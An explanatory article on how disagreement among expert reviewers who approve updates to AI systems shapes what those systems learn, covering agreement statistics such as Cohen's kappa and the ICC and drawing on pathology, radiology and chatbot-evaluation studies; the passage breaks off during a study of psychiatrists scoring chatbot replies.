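# How disagreement between expert reviewers affects what AI systems learn

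## What an overseen update is and how reviewer agreement is measured

Many AI systems keep changing after release. They store new facts and instructions, take in corrections from users, and are trained further on examples that people have labelled. An overseen update is a change to what an AI system knows or does that takes effect only after a person approves it. It may be a new label, a correction, a stored rule or a preference used in training. The gate is the point at which someone approves the update, rejects it or sends it back.

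The reviewer at the gate is often a specialist, such as a physician or an engineer who runs the service concerned. Qualified specialists disagree, especially on novel cases, which existing rules, examples or categories do not clearly settle. At a single-reviewer gate, where one person decides, what the system learns therefore depends partly on who reviews the case. An organisation can instead use a panel, which combines the judgments of two or more reviewers but takes more time and money. Whether a panel is worth using depends on how much reviewers differ, which the organisation can measure.

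### From a novel case to a changed system

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, surveyed software-writing agents that revise their own memory, tools or program code, and wrote the gated update as a single rule. Let z(t) be the system's stored state at time t and u a proposed change. Then

z(t+1) = Apply(z(t), u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1, and z(t+1) = z(t) otherwise.

Here v stands for the results of any tests, p for where the proposal came from and who has authority over it, and ρ for how widely the system may reuse it. The gate can consist of automatic checks, company policy, a person's approval or some mixture. The update is overseen when a person's approval is one of the conditions. Updates to the memories and skills of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, are overseen because it applies what it extracts from past sessions only after someone approves it.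 Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory first and lets people inspect and edit it afterwards, so its updates take effect without prior approval.

The rule has two branches, and a reviewer's decision selects one of them. If two reviewers would decide differently about u, they would produce different systems, and the difference would carry over to every later case that u affects.

Meta's Diviner is a large-scale working example. It is an AI agent that investigates failures in the company's computing infrastructure by querying logs and metrics and testing competing explanations. It reports a likely cause to the engineers on duty, who decide what to do. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's diagnostic knowledge changes over time through updates to a library of written procedures and tools outside the model, while the underlying model stays the same.

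An update starts with incidents that the library handles badly. In one class of incident, rejected requests always rose suddenly and processes kept terminating, but the cause could be a failure in an upstream service, test traffic, a configuration change or requests in an incompatible format. Service experts wrote checks for these possibilities, and reviews after later incidents led to more branches.

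After the engineers have dealt with an incident, an automated judge compares Diviner's saved investigation with the outcome the engineers reviewed and tags the failures. A pipeline groups recurring tags and drafts the smallest change that could address the failures. If a diagnostic procedure was missing, the pipeline drafts a new or revised skill (Diviner's term for the instructions for one check). If the checks ran in the wrong order, it drafts a change to the workflow that connects them. Each proposal includes the cases that prompted it, a named owner and the expected effect.

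Software then checks the proposed change in a step called replay. The old and new versions work through the same past incidents, using the inputs and tool responses the system captured at the time but not the conclusions people reached later. The new version must do better on the cases it targets without getting materially worse in accuracy, speed or use of tools. If it passes, the proposal becomes eligible for review by the owner of that skill or workflow, who reads the change, the evidence for it, the replay results and any regressions, and then approves, revises or rejects it. An approved change becomes a new version that later investigations can use and that Meta can still roll back.

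Over more than 100 cycles, this process produced about 30 proposed new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that passed the earlier checks. Skills that were updated and re-evaluated scored 20–40% higher than before, but Ghosh and colleagues caution that these are early before-and-after measurements on few incidents and do not establish that the updates improve future investigations.

The 90% acceptance rate also doesn't measure consistency between owners, because Ghosh and colleagues report no second owner's opinion on the same proposals. Suppose two owners had reviewed the same 100 proposals and each had accepted 90. They could have rejected the same ten, or each could have rejected a different ten, in which case the outcomes of 20 proposals would have depended on which owner was asked. Nor does the rate distinguish good proposals from lenient owners, because only the owner responsible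 for each proposal reviewed it.

### Why one reviewer per case hides disagreement

Disagreement can be measured only when at least two reviewers independently judge the same case. A case is discordant if they reach different decisions. A log with one decision per entry therefore contains no discordant cases, however often reviewers would have disagreed if they had judged the same cases.

An approval record may have room for only one reviewer's judgment. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for the operations by which AI agents store and delete memories. It includes an optional human gate, so that the agent cannot access a proposed memory until a reviewer commits or rejects it. The resulting record has fields for the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and, optionally, the reason, but none for a second opinion. Another optional feature tracks which kinds of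 proposal the reviewer always approves and, after a set number of consistent decisions, lets them through automatically. The decisions need only be consistent with that reviewer's own earlier choices, so one person's habit becomes a rule, and a colleague who would have rejected the same proposals never sees them. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about software agents, that who gave the feedback and how far that person's remit extends matter when deciding whether a preference should become general.

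Training on human preferences has the same structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and further training moves the main model towards higher-scoring outputs. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single labeller judged most comparisons of two summaries. About 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team calculate that labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The team knew that several labels per comparison would be more reliable, but usually collected one to cover more comparisons.

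Single labels were the convention in 2020 and still are. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four judgments of every comparison, two from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Its experiments randomly kept one of the four for each comparison in the training set, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", which removed any disagreement among the four from the training data.

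Even when two people judge the same material, the published results may not show how much they disagreed. To check Diviner's automated judge, two domain experts independently scored a sample of investigations and then resolved their differences. Ghosh and colleagues compared the judge with the agreed scores, but they do not report how often the two experts had differed.

People inside such organisations tend to underestimate how much their experts disagree. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes insurance executives who expected modest differences between the premiums their underwriters set. The measured differences were five times as large as expected. An executive who sees only one premium per customer can't compare what different underwriters would charge.

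### Kappa

Once two reviewers have judged the same cases, the simplest measure is the share on which they agree. The trouble with it is that some agreement comes free. Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither reads the proposals. Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of cases on which the two reviewers gave the same answer. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer kept the same overall approval rate but decided without regard to the case. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

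Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 proposals. Both approve 70, both reject 10, and they disagree on 20, with each reviewer approving ten that the other rejects. Their agreement is 80%. Each reviewer approves 80 proposals and rejects 20, so the agreement expected by chance is Pe = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Cohen's κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

If both reviewers instead approve the same 40 and reject the same 40, with the 20 disagreements split evenly as before, agreement is still 80%. Each reviewer has approved 50 and rejected 50, so Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

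The reviewers disagreed equally often in the two examples, but κ is lower in the first because the answers were more lopsided. κ depends on how common each answer is (its prevalence), and statisticians speak of a kappa paradox when high agreement comes with a low κ. The lower κ reflects a real difference between the examples, though it can look like a defect. In the first example, when one reviewer rejects a proposal, the other also rejects it only half the time (10 of 20), compared with 80% of the time (40 of 50) in the second. If the purpose of the gate is to stop bad updates, the first pair is less dependable at the part of the job that matters. Describing a pair also requires the disagreement rate, which shows how many outcomes depend on the choice of reviewer and is 20 in 100 in both examples.

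The effect can be large in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, use a study in which two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and judged whether each eye was sound enough for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), but κ was only 0.18. They both said "yes" to 52 eyes and "no" to one, and disagreed on the other seven. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures so that shared "yes" and "no" verdicts were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, κ rose to 0.77.

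The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 60 eyes. The 95% confidence interval for the original figure runs from −0.02 to 0.38. A κ is hard to interpret without the underlying counts and a confidence interval.

Writers often describe κ values in words, most commonly using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). It runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Landis and Koch created the scale to discuss a single example, two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, from the University of York, presents their scale alongside a later one by the statistician Douglas Altman, which uses different words for some of the same values.

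| Cases | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals, mostly approved | 80% | 68% | 0.375 | fair | fair |
| 100 proposals, evenly divided | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| Left eyes, as examined | 88% | 86% | 0.18 | slight | poor |
| Left eyes, rebalanced | 88% | 50% | 0.77 | substantial | good |

The words used to describe levels of agreement are conventions, and agreement that is high enough for sorting support tickets may be far too low for approving a medical rule. Comparing κ across fields can also mislead, because a low value may result more from one answer being rare than from reviewers disagreeing often.

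One correction statisticians have proposed, the prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa, is 2 × Po − 1. It gives 0.60 for both sets of proposals and 0.77 for the left eyes before and after rebalancing. It is stable because it treats every set of cases as evenly divided, and critics object that real caseloads are not. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends looking at each category's contribution to kappa separately, which for a gate would mean examining approvals and rejections separately. This seems more useful because it shows where the reviewers disagree.

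### The intraclass correlation and three kinds of noise

Kappa suits categorical decisions. When reviewers give scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. Landis and Koch describe kappa as directly analogous to the ICC.

Suppose several reviewers score the same proposals from 0 to 10. Real differences between the proposals contribute a variance of 4, differences in how strict the reviewers are contribute 1, and everything else contributes 3. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50, so half the variation in scores comes from real differences between the proposals. Some versions of the ICC leave strictness out of the denominator, because a reviewer who is equally strict with every proposal still ranks them in the same order. That would be a mistake for a gate with a pass mark, because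 strictness affects which proposals pass.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of cases. If the proposals were more alike, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same reviewers would produce an ICC of 1 / 5 = 0.20.

The part of the variation that comes from the reviewing is what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise. They distinguish three sources:

- **Level noise** arises because some reviewers are stricter than others overall. One owner approves nine of ten proposals, and a colleague approves six of the same ten.
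- **Pattern noise** arises because reviewers react differently to particular cases. Two owners each approve seven in ten, but one is wary of changes to access permissions and the other of anything that slows the system down, so they reject different proposals.
- **Occasion noise** is variation in one reviewer's judgment of the same case at different times. An owner rejects on a tired Friday afternoon what the same owner would have approved on Monday.

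In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years. They consider pattern noise the largest of the three kinds of noise in many settings, and also the least obvious. A manager trying to improve a gate can spot level noise by comparing approval rates, provided the reviewers see similar cases, and can correct it by asking the stricter reviewers to relax. But two reviewers with identical approval rates may still disagree about many individual proposals, which this comparison would not show.

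HealthBench is a dataset in which physicians marked whether chatbot answers to health questions met written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) divided the variation in those marks by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from neither. They interpret the 2.4% as level noise and the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined.

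The second half of that reading goes too far. The study's statistical model had no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in answer quality. A rough correction is possible from the study's numbers. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed when marking the same case. For yes/no marks, the variance among reviewers of one case is half the rate at which pairs disagree, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.18. Around 60% of the variation therefore came from physicians marking the same case differently. The conclusion that level noise is a small part of the disagreement still holds.

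Separating pattern noise from occasion noise is harder, because the same reviewer has to judge the same case twice without remembering the first answer, and few datasets allow this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) approximates this test with pairs of similar prompts from two collections of human ratings. In PRISM, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. In PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Because the prompts were similar rather than identical, an annotator may have had a good reason to score them differently, so these figures combine occasion noise with sensitivity to detail. They still make it hard to assume that a single label records a fixed opinion.

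### Consistency and correctness

These measures capture whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two of Diviner's artifact owners might both believe that a query timing out proves there is no fault. They would then approve the same faulty skills, their κ could be 1, and the system would learn the error. Kowalska and colleagues make the same observation about examiners who misread a grading guideline in the same way. A low κ is ambiguous too, since it can come from pairing an accurate reviewer with a careless one.

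Sibony and Sunstein use the word bias for error that reviewers share and noise for error that they do not. When the judgment is a number, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance due to noise. Agreement statistics reflect only the noise. A panel of people with the same training can reduce noise without reducing the bias.

Disagreement between two reviewers sets a minimum for their average error rate. When they give opposite answers to a question that has one right answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 proposals, they have made at least 20 errors in 200 judgments, an average error rate of at least 10%. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because both reviewers could be wrong about any of the 80 proposals they agreed on.

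Measuring correctness requires a reference standard, an answer that everyone treats as correct when scoring reviewers or models. For some updates, later events provide one, as when a test confirms a diagnosis or a fix ends an outage. For others, the standard is itself a judgment. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers used their own preferences as the standard for scoring labellers. On the comparisons the researchers had labelled most heavily, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

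## How often pathologists and radiologists disagree in reading tests

In a reading test, researchers give the same slides or scans to many specialists, who each record a diagnosis without seeing the others'. The results show disagreement that would not appear in a log with one reviewer per case. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, and radiologists, who diagnose it from scans, have taken many such tests.

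Researchers can score the answers by counting how often two readers of the same case agree, or by comparing each reader with a reference standard, usually a diagnosis agreed on by a few leading specialists. The two scores can differ. If two pathologists each match the reference on 80% of slides, they may agree with each other on 60% to 100% of slides, depending on whether they differ from the reference on the same ones. Agreement between readers is the more relevant score for a gate, but comparison with a reference helps to show which cases cause disagreement.

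### Breast biopsies

A pathologist reading a breast biopsy has to put it in a category, although the tissue varies gradually from harmless to cancerous. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) used four categories. From mildest to most severe, they are benign without atypia, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive carcinoma. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the woman's risk of developing it. In DCIS, abnormal cells fill milk ducts but have not broken out of them, and invasive carcinoma means they have broken out.

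The Breast Pathology Study used 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, divided into four sets of 60. Each of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states read one set, with one slide per case and no time limit. They knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. This produced 6,900 readings, 27 to 30 for each slide. Three internationally recognised specialists supplied the reference diagnoses by reading the slides separately and then meeting to resolve their differences.

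| Reference diagnosis | Readings | Same as reference | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | 96% | – | 4% |
| All | 6,900 | 75.3% | 10% | 15% |

The overall figure of 75.3% averages very different results. Pathologists almost always recognised invasive cancer, but they matched the reference on atypia slightly less than half the time. On one atypia slide, 13 of 27 pathologists diagnosed atypia, nine called the biopsy benign and five called it DCIS. Two of the 27 picked at random would have agreed only 35% of the time. The difference matters to the patient because a DCIS diagnosis can lead to surgery, radiation or hormone treatment. If a hospital added that slide to an AI system's training set with one pathologist's diagnosis as the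 label, the system could learn any of the three answers.

Choosing a more experienced reader helps only a little. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference on 72% of readings, and those who saw 20 or more matched it on 80%. Pathologists with no academic post matched it on 74%, and those based mainly at an academic centre matched it on 81%. Both differences are much smaller than the 48-point gap between invasive cancer and atypia in how often pathologists matched the reference.

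The pathologists had some sense of when their readings were uncertain. They indicated that they would have liked a second opinion on about 36% of readings, and those matched the reference 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the rest. But the rest were so numerous that they still produced about 800 of the roughly 1,700 disagreements with the reference. Calling in a second reviewer only when the first asked for one would therefore have missed nearly half of the disagreements.

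### Skin biopsies, read twice

Joann Elmore, who led the breast study, once had a skin biopsy that received three different independent interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. Her experience prompted the Melanoma Pathology Study, which Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. In the study, 187 pathologists from ten US states each read 48 biopsies from a pool of 240, all of moles or other growths of pigment cells.

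The pathologists could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and they used an average of ten different terms per slide. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 terms. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the team sorted them into five classes by what a doctor would do next. Class I covers ordinary moles, which need no further treatment. Class II covers moderately abnormal moles, and class III covers severely abnormal moles and melanoma that has not yet invaded deeper tissue. Class IV covers thin invasive melanomas, and class V covers thicker ones, for which treatment may extend to the lymph nodes.

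Even after this simplification, the pathologists matched the reference diagnosis on only 25% of readings in class II, 40% in class III and 43% in class IV, compared with 92% in class I and 72% in class V. For the class II slides, 63% of readings chose class I instead. Most readings of these slides therefore agreed with one another but not with the three experts, which looks more like a difference in where the two groups draw the line between classes than like random variation.

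Two pathologists reading the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time, with a κ of 0.42.

The study also measured how often specialists repeat their own diagnosis. At least eight months after the first round, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again, in a new order and without being told they had seen them before. They gave the same class 67% of the time (κ 0.57). They repeated 83% of their class V diagnoses and 35% of their class II diagnoses.

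Pairs of pathologists disagreed on 45% of readings, and individual pathologists disagreed with their own earlier answers on 33%. Taken at face value, roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between colleagues would be occasion noise, and the rest would come from differences in strictness and outlook. The split is approximate because not everyone took part in the second round and some pathologists may have changed their criteria between rounds. Still, a single-reviewer gate that always sent cases to the same person would remove differences between people but leave the variation within that person, which was the larger part in this test.

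### Objections to the tests

Pathologists can fairly object to treating the breast study's 75.3% as the accuracy of real diagnoses. Elmore and colleagues anticipated most of the objections to the study and answered some better than others.

In practice, a pathologist usually has several slides per case and can order deeper sections or special stains before deciding. The researchers used one slide per case because a longer test would have attracted fewer participants. Participants read the same slide that the experts had picked as best representing their diagnosis, so missing tissue does not easily explain why so many participants reached a different answer. Extra stains might still have settled some cases. The one-slide limit matters less for skin, where many biopsies yield only one slide and the diagnosis often depends on one area of it.

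The participants also had no colleagues to consult, as the researchers acknowledge. Simulations based on the same readings have since estimated how much a second opinion would help. But for checks that rely on a single reviewer, a pathologist working alone is the right comparison.

The objection about the mix of cases is harder to dismiss. Atypia accounts for 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice but made up 30% of the test, because the researchers wanted enough difficult cases to measure agreement precisely. They reply that it wasn't feasible to mix so many test cases into pathologists' daily work unnoticed, and that among participants who answered a later survey, 23% said they always saw cases like these and 51% said they often did. The survey doesn't settle the objection, because pathologists may often see such cases and still see far more easy ones.

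In the melanoma study, 52% of test readings matched the reference. Elmore and colleagues then recalculated their results using the mix of skin biopsies in a large US health plan, where 83% fall in class I. With that mix, they estimate that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses.

The same correction lowers the estimated agreement for the middle classes. Class III diagnoses in the test matched the reference diagnosis 47% of the time, but with the ordinary mix of cases the estimate falls to 35%. For class IV it falls from 67% to 51%. Ordinary moles are so common that even a small share of them, misread as something worse, makes up a large part of the diagnoses in the middle classes. An organisation that looked only at overall agreement would conclude that its reviewers were reliable, even though a second review would not confirm around half or more of their decisions in the difficult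 classes.

A critic might also question the reference because, as the breast researchers acknowledge, nobody has shown that the experts' categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. The researchers therefore identified 17 cases on which the experts had initially been split and the participants' most common answer differed from the final reference. The results changed little when they used the participants' answer as the reference for those cases or dropped the cases. In the melanoma study, more than 40% of readings in classes II to IV differed from the reference, whether it came from the three experts, the most common answer among the specially trained participants or the most common answer among all participants.

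These tests are still artificial, because no patient's treatment is at stake. Records of routine work avoid that problem, and breast screening provides a very large set of them.

### Mammograms and lung scans

In England's national breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed records from 2012 to 2014 for 401,682 women whose second reader had not seen the first reader's decision. The two readers agreed on 93.6% of women attending their first screen and 97.2% of those who had attended before. κ was 0.62 in both groups.

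Most women plainly need no recall, which inflates the agreement percentages. The original counts allow a stricter comparison, limited to women whom at least one reader wanted to recall. Both readers wanted to recall 48% of these women at first screens and 46% at later ones, so in more than half of these non-routine cases the decision depended on the reader.

Quinn and colleagues argue that κ is the wrong measure here because recall is so rare. They prefer measures that show lower agreement at first screens, when readers have no earlier images for comparison. Readers disagreed on 6.4% of first screens and 2.8% of later ones. But when one reader recommended recall, the other was no less likely to agree at a first screen than at a later one. The lack of earlier images seems to have produced more doubtful cases without making readers more likely to disagree about each one, which is consistent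 with the unchanged κ.

A similar check reverses another of the paper's conclusions. Raw agreement was lower for women who turned out to have cancer, at about 90%. But at later screens, when at least one reader recalled a woman, both did so 82% of the time if she had cancer and 38% of the time if she didn't. Most disagreements were over false alarms, and readers were fairly consistent about cancers that at least one of them could see.

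Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. They seem to have recalled different additional women, which is pattern noise. *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density* shows level noise instead. One reader put 40% of women in the two densest categories, and the other put 28% there. Both readers chose those categories for 28% of women, so the first reader had added more women to the group the second reader chose.

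Lung cancer screening has more detailed rules, the American College of Radiology's Lung-RADS scheme, which sorts CT scans by the size, type and growth of the most suspicious nodule (a small spot in the lung). The category determines whether the patient returns in a year, returns sooner or has further tests. *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs* (van Riel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which seven readers categorised 160 scans. Two readers of the same scan chose different categories 29% of the time. The κ was 0.67, with partial credit for near misses. In 8% of all paired readings, the difference would have changed the patient's follow-up by at least nine months.

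In 74% of the disagreements, the readers had picked different nodules as the most suspicious one. Written rules for classifying a nodule could not help much with that, because the readers were applying them to different nodules. When two readers picked the same nodule and still disagreed, the usual cause was its measured diameter. A difference of about 2 mm can change the follow-up for a solid nodule from an annual scan to a scan in three months.

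*Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement between hospitals under related versions of the scheme. It studied 60 patients whom 29 smaller hospitals had referred to a Korean university hospital. The smaller hospitals and the university hospital assigned different categories to half the patients (κ 0.30), and in 21 of those 30 cases the recommended follow-up differed by at least nine months. The university hospital's readings agreed far better with those of a chest radiologist who reviewed the scans blind (κ 0.82).

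Neither κ applies directly to ordinary screening. The smaller hospitals mostly refer patients whose scans have worried them, so the sample contains few of the clear scans on which everyone would agree. The blind reviewer belonged to the university team and had produced some of its original readings, so the κ of 0.82 partly reflects one person's agreement with their own earlier readings. Unlike in van Riel's test, none of the disagreements came from choosing different nodules, probably because the second radiologist knew from the referral where to look. Ten of the 30 disagreements were about what the abnormality was, for instance whether it was a tumour or an infection.

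In studies of breast imaging, too, readers mostly agree less in the middle of the scale. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* covers breast ultrasound under BI-RADS, the standard American reporting scheme. Readers agreed substantially on category 5, the most suspicious, but varied on "possibly benign" and "suspicious" masses. In *Beyond Cancer Detection* (2025), five radiologists rated breast density on 213 contrast-enhanced mammograms. Their agreement (κ) was 0.74 for the less dense breasts and 0.62 for the denser ones, which are harder to interpret.

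Middle categories are not always unreliable. In *Accuracy of imaging of BI-RADS 4 subcategorizations in breast lesion diagnosis*, two readers who subdivided the "suspicious" category reached a weighted κ of 0.79. In *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022* (2026), two sonographers applied an ultrasound scheme to 282 ovarian and related masses and chose the same category for 96% of them, and agreement was no lower in the middle categories. However, two people who happen to read alike can produce a result like this, and every mass in the ovarian study had gone to surgery.

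### Scans from the first weeks of COVID-19

All these tests involve diseases that specialists have studied for decades, but in March 2020 radiologists had to interpret chest scans for COVID-19, which none of them had seen a few months before. The Dutch Radiological Society quickly wrote CO-RADS, a scheme that grades suspicion of the disease in the lungs from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with 3 for scans that could equally show something else.

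In *CO-RADS*, Prokop, van Everdingen and colleagues (2020) tested the scheme of that name on 105 chest CT scans from patients at an emergency department between 14 and 25 March. The eight readers came from seven hospitals. Four had less than five years' experience of chest CT, but all eight had already used the scheme on at least 30 scans. Agreement between them was κ = 0.47 overall. It was higher for categories 1 (0.58) and 5 (0.68) than for categories 2 (0.36), 3 (0.31) and 4 (0.20).

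The readers were almost always right about the scans they found most typical. Of 286 readings in category 5, only one was a false positive when the team checked them against laboratory tests and the clinical diagnosis. The "equivocal" readings in category 3 were indeed inconclusive, since 42% of them belonged to patients who had the disease.

A year later, *Comparison of the CO-RADS and the RSNA chest CT classification system* (Abdel-Tawab, Basha and colleagues, 2021) reported a κ of 0.80 for the same scheme. This may not mean that radiologists had learned to read the disease, because the three readers had been trained in the scheme and knew that all 359 patients had tested positive. The high κ mostly reflects how few scans fell in the middle of the scale, since 92% were in category 1 or 5. Only seven were in category 3, where agreement was no better than chance (κ −0.02). That figure is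 very imprecise with so few scans, but it gives no sign of improvement in the middle of the scale.

The wording of a grading scheme's categories, as well as the scans themselves, can affect how consistently radiologists grade. In *A head-to-head comparison of the intra- and interobserver agreement*, three radiologists graded COVID-19 scans twice under each of two schemes, CO-RADS and COVID-RADS. Their median agreement with their own earlier grades was 0.81 under CO-RADS and 0.60 under COVID-RADS.

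### Can borderline cases stand in for novel ones?

Most evidence on disagreement concerns borderline cases, which lie near the boundary between two known categories. A gate for an AI system must also handle new cases, where reviewers have little experience. The melanoma and COVID-19 tests allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of case, because both used five ordered categories and many readers.

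The κ value that Prokop and colleagues give for each category can be converted into the chance that a second reader picks that category when the first reader has, which is easier to interpret. This chance is p + κ(1 − p), where p is the category's share of all readings. Category 4 has a κ of 0.20 and received 97 of the 840 readings, so p is 0.115 and the chance is 0.115 + 0.20 × 0.885, or about 29%. Elmore and colleagues report the equivalent figures for melanoma directly.

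| First reading | Skin biopsy, second pathologist | Skin biopsy, same pathologist later | COVID-19 scan, second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 77% | 66% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 48% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 29% |
| 5 | 77% | 83% | 79% |
| All | 55% | 67% | 59% |

The mix of cases differed, so the table can't show which task was harder. Some dip in agreement is also expected in the middle of any ordered scale, because a middle category has two neighbours and an end category has only one. In the columns for two readers, radiologists a few weeks into a new disease agreed with each other about as often as pathologists did on an old one. The radiologists agreed well on typical scans and less in the middle of the scale, as the pathologists did. In these two tests, a case's distance from a boundary affected agreement more than how long the profession had known the disease.

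Disagreement over borderline cases doesn't seem to go away with familiarity. Studies from the 1990s found that pathologists struggled to agree on atypia and DCIS, and the Breast Pathology Study found the same difficulty some two decades later. Pathologists also disagree about the severity of DCIS. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, cites 12 studies of how they grade it, in which most κ values were below 0.60.

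Evidence from borderline cases is therefore a reasonable guide to novel cases that fall between existing categories, but a weaker guide to cases that fit no category. COVID-19 was new, but its signs on a scan, such as hazy patches in the lungs, were familiar from other infections, and the readers had a written scheme listing which signs counted. A reviewer deciding whether an AI system should store a rule for a new kind of request may have neither familiar signs nor a written scheme to rely on.

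Reviewers of an unprecedented update probably disagree more than the reading tests suggest. When pathologists could name skin lesions in their own preferred terms, they typically gave a slide ten different names, and agreement looked respectable only after the researchers grouped the names into five classes. In the lung test, readers with a shared set of rules still looked at different nodules. Reviewers of an unprecedented update could disagree both about what to call the problem and about which part of the update deserves attention, and a test form with five fixed boxes would record little of that disagreement.

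## How often experts disagree when they review AI output

An expert reviewing a chatbot's reply has more to weigh than a pathologist reading a slide. The reply can be accurate but cold, or kind but careless about risk, and few professions have a settled standard for judging it. Two studies from 2026 measured how much experts disagree about such replies, and their results seem to conflict. In one, three psychiatrists disagreed so much that the researchers doubt whether the psychiatrists' averaged scores can serve as a reference standard. In the other, which covers 186 physicians, which physician gave a score explained almost none of the variation in scores.

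### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, wrote 90 messages like those people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the sender described it. In one version of a message about drinking, the sender only hints that his after-work routine has grown more elaborate. In another, he writes that he is drinking far more than he used to and has terrible hangovers. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

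Three certified psychiatrists, called A, B and C, scored every reply on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. The scales ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of each level. Before scoring the replies alone, the three spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed.

| Factor | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC, single rater |
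|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
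| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Agreement was highest on active listening, but even there, real differences between the replies accounted for only about 30% of the variation in scores. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to only between 0.22 and 0.56.

The reviewers agreed least on boundaries, which measured how clearly a reply conveys what an AI cannot do and when the user needs professional help. Reviewer C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while Reviewer A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. If a company trained a model only on replies that scored at least 3 for boundaries, it would keep nearly all 360 using A's scores, but at most 28 using C's.

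Most of the disagreement about boundaries came from differences in how strict the psychiatrists were overall. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement about a reply as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. For boundaries, this distance was about 0.77 points, and it would still have been 0.69 if each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score. For severity of harm, the equivalent figures are 0.48 and 0.27, so a larger share of that disagreement was about particular replies.

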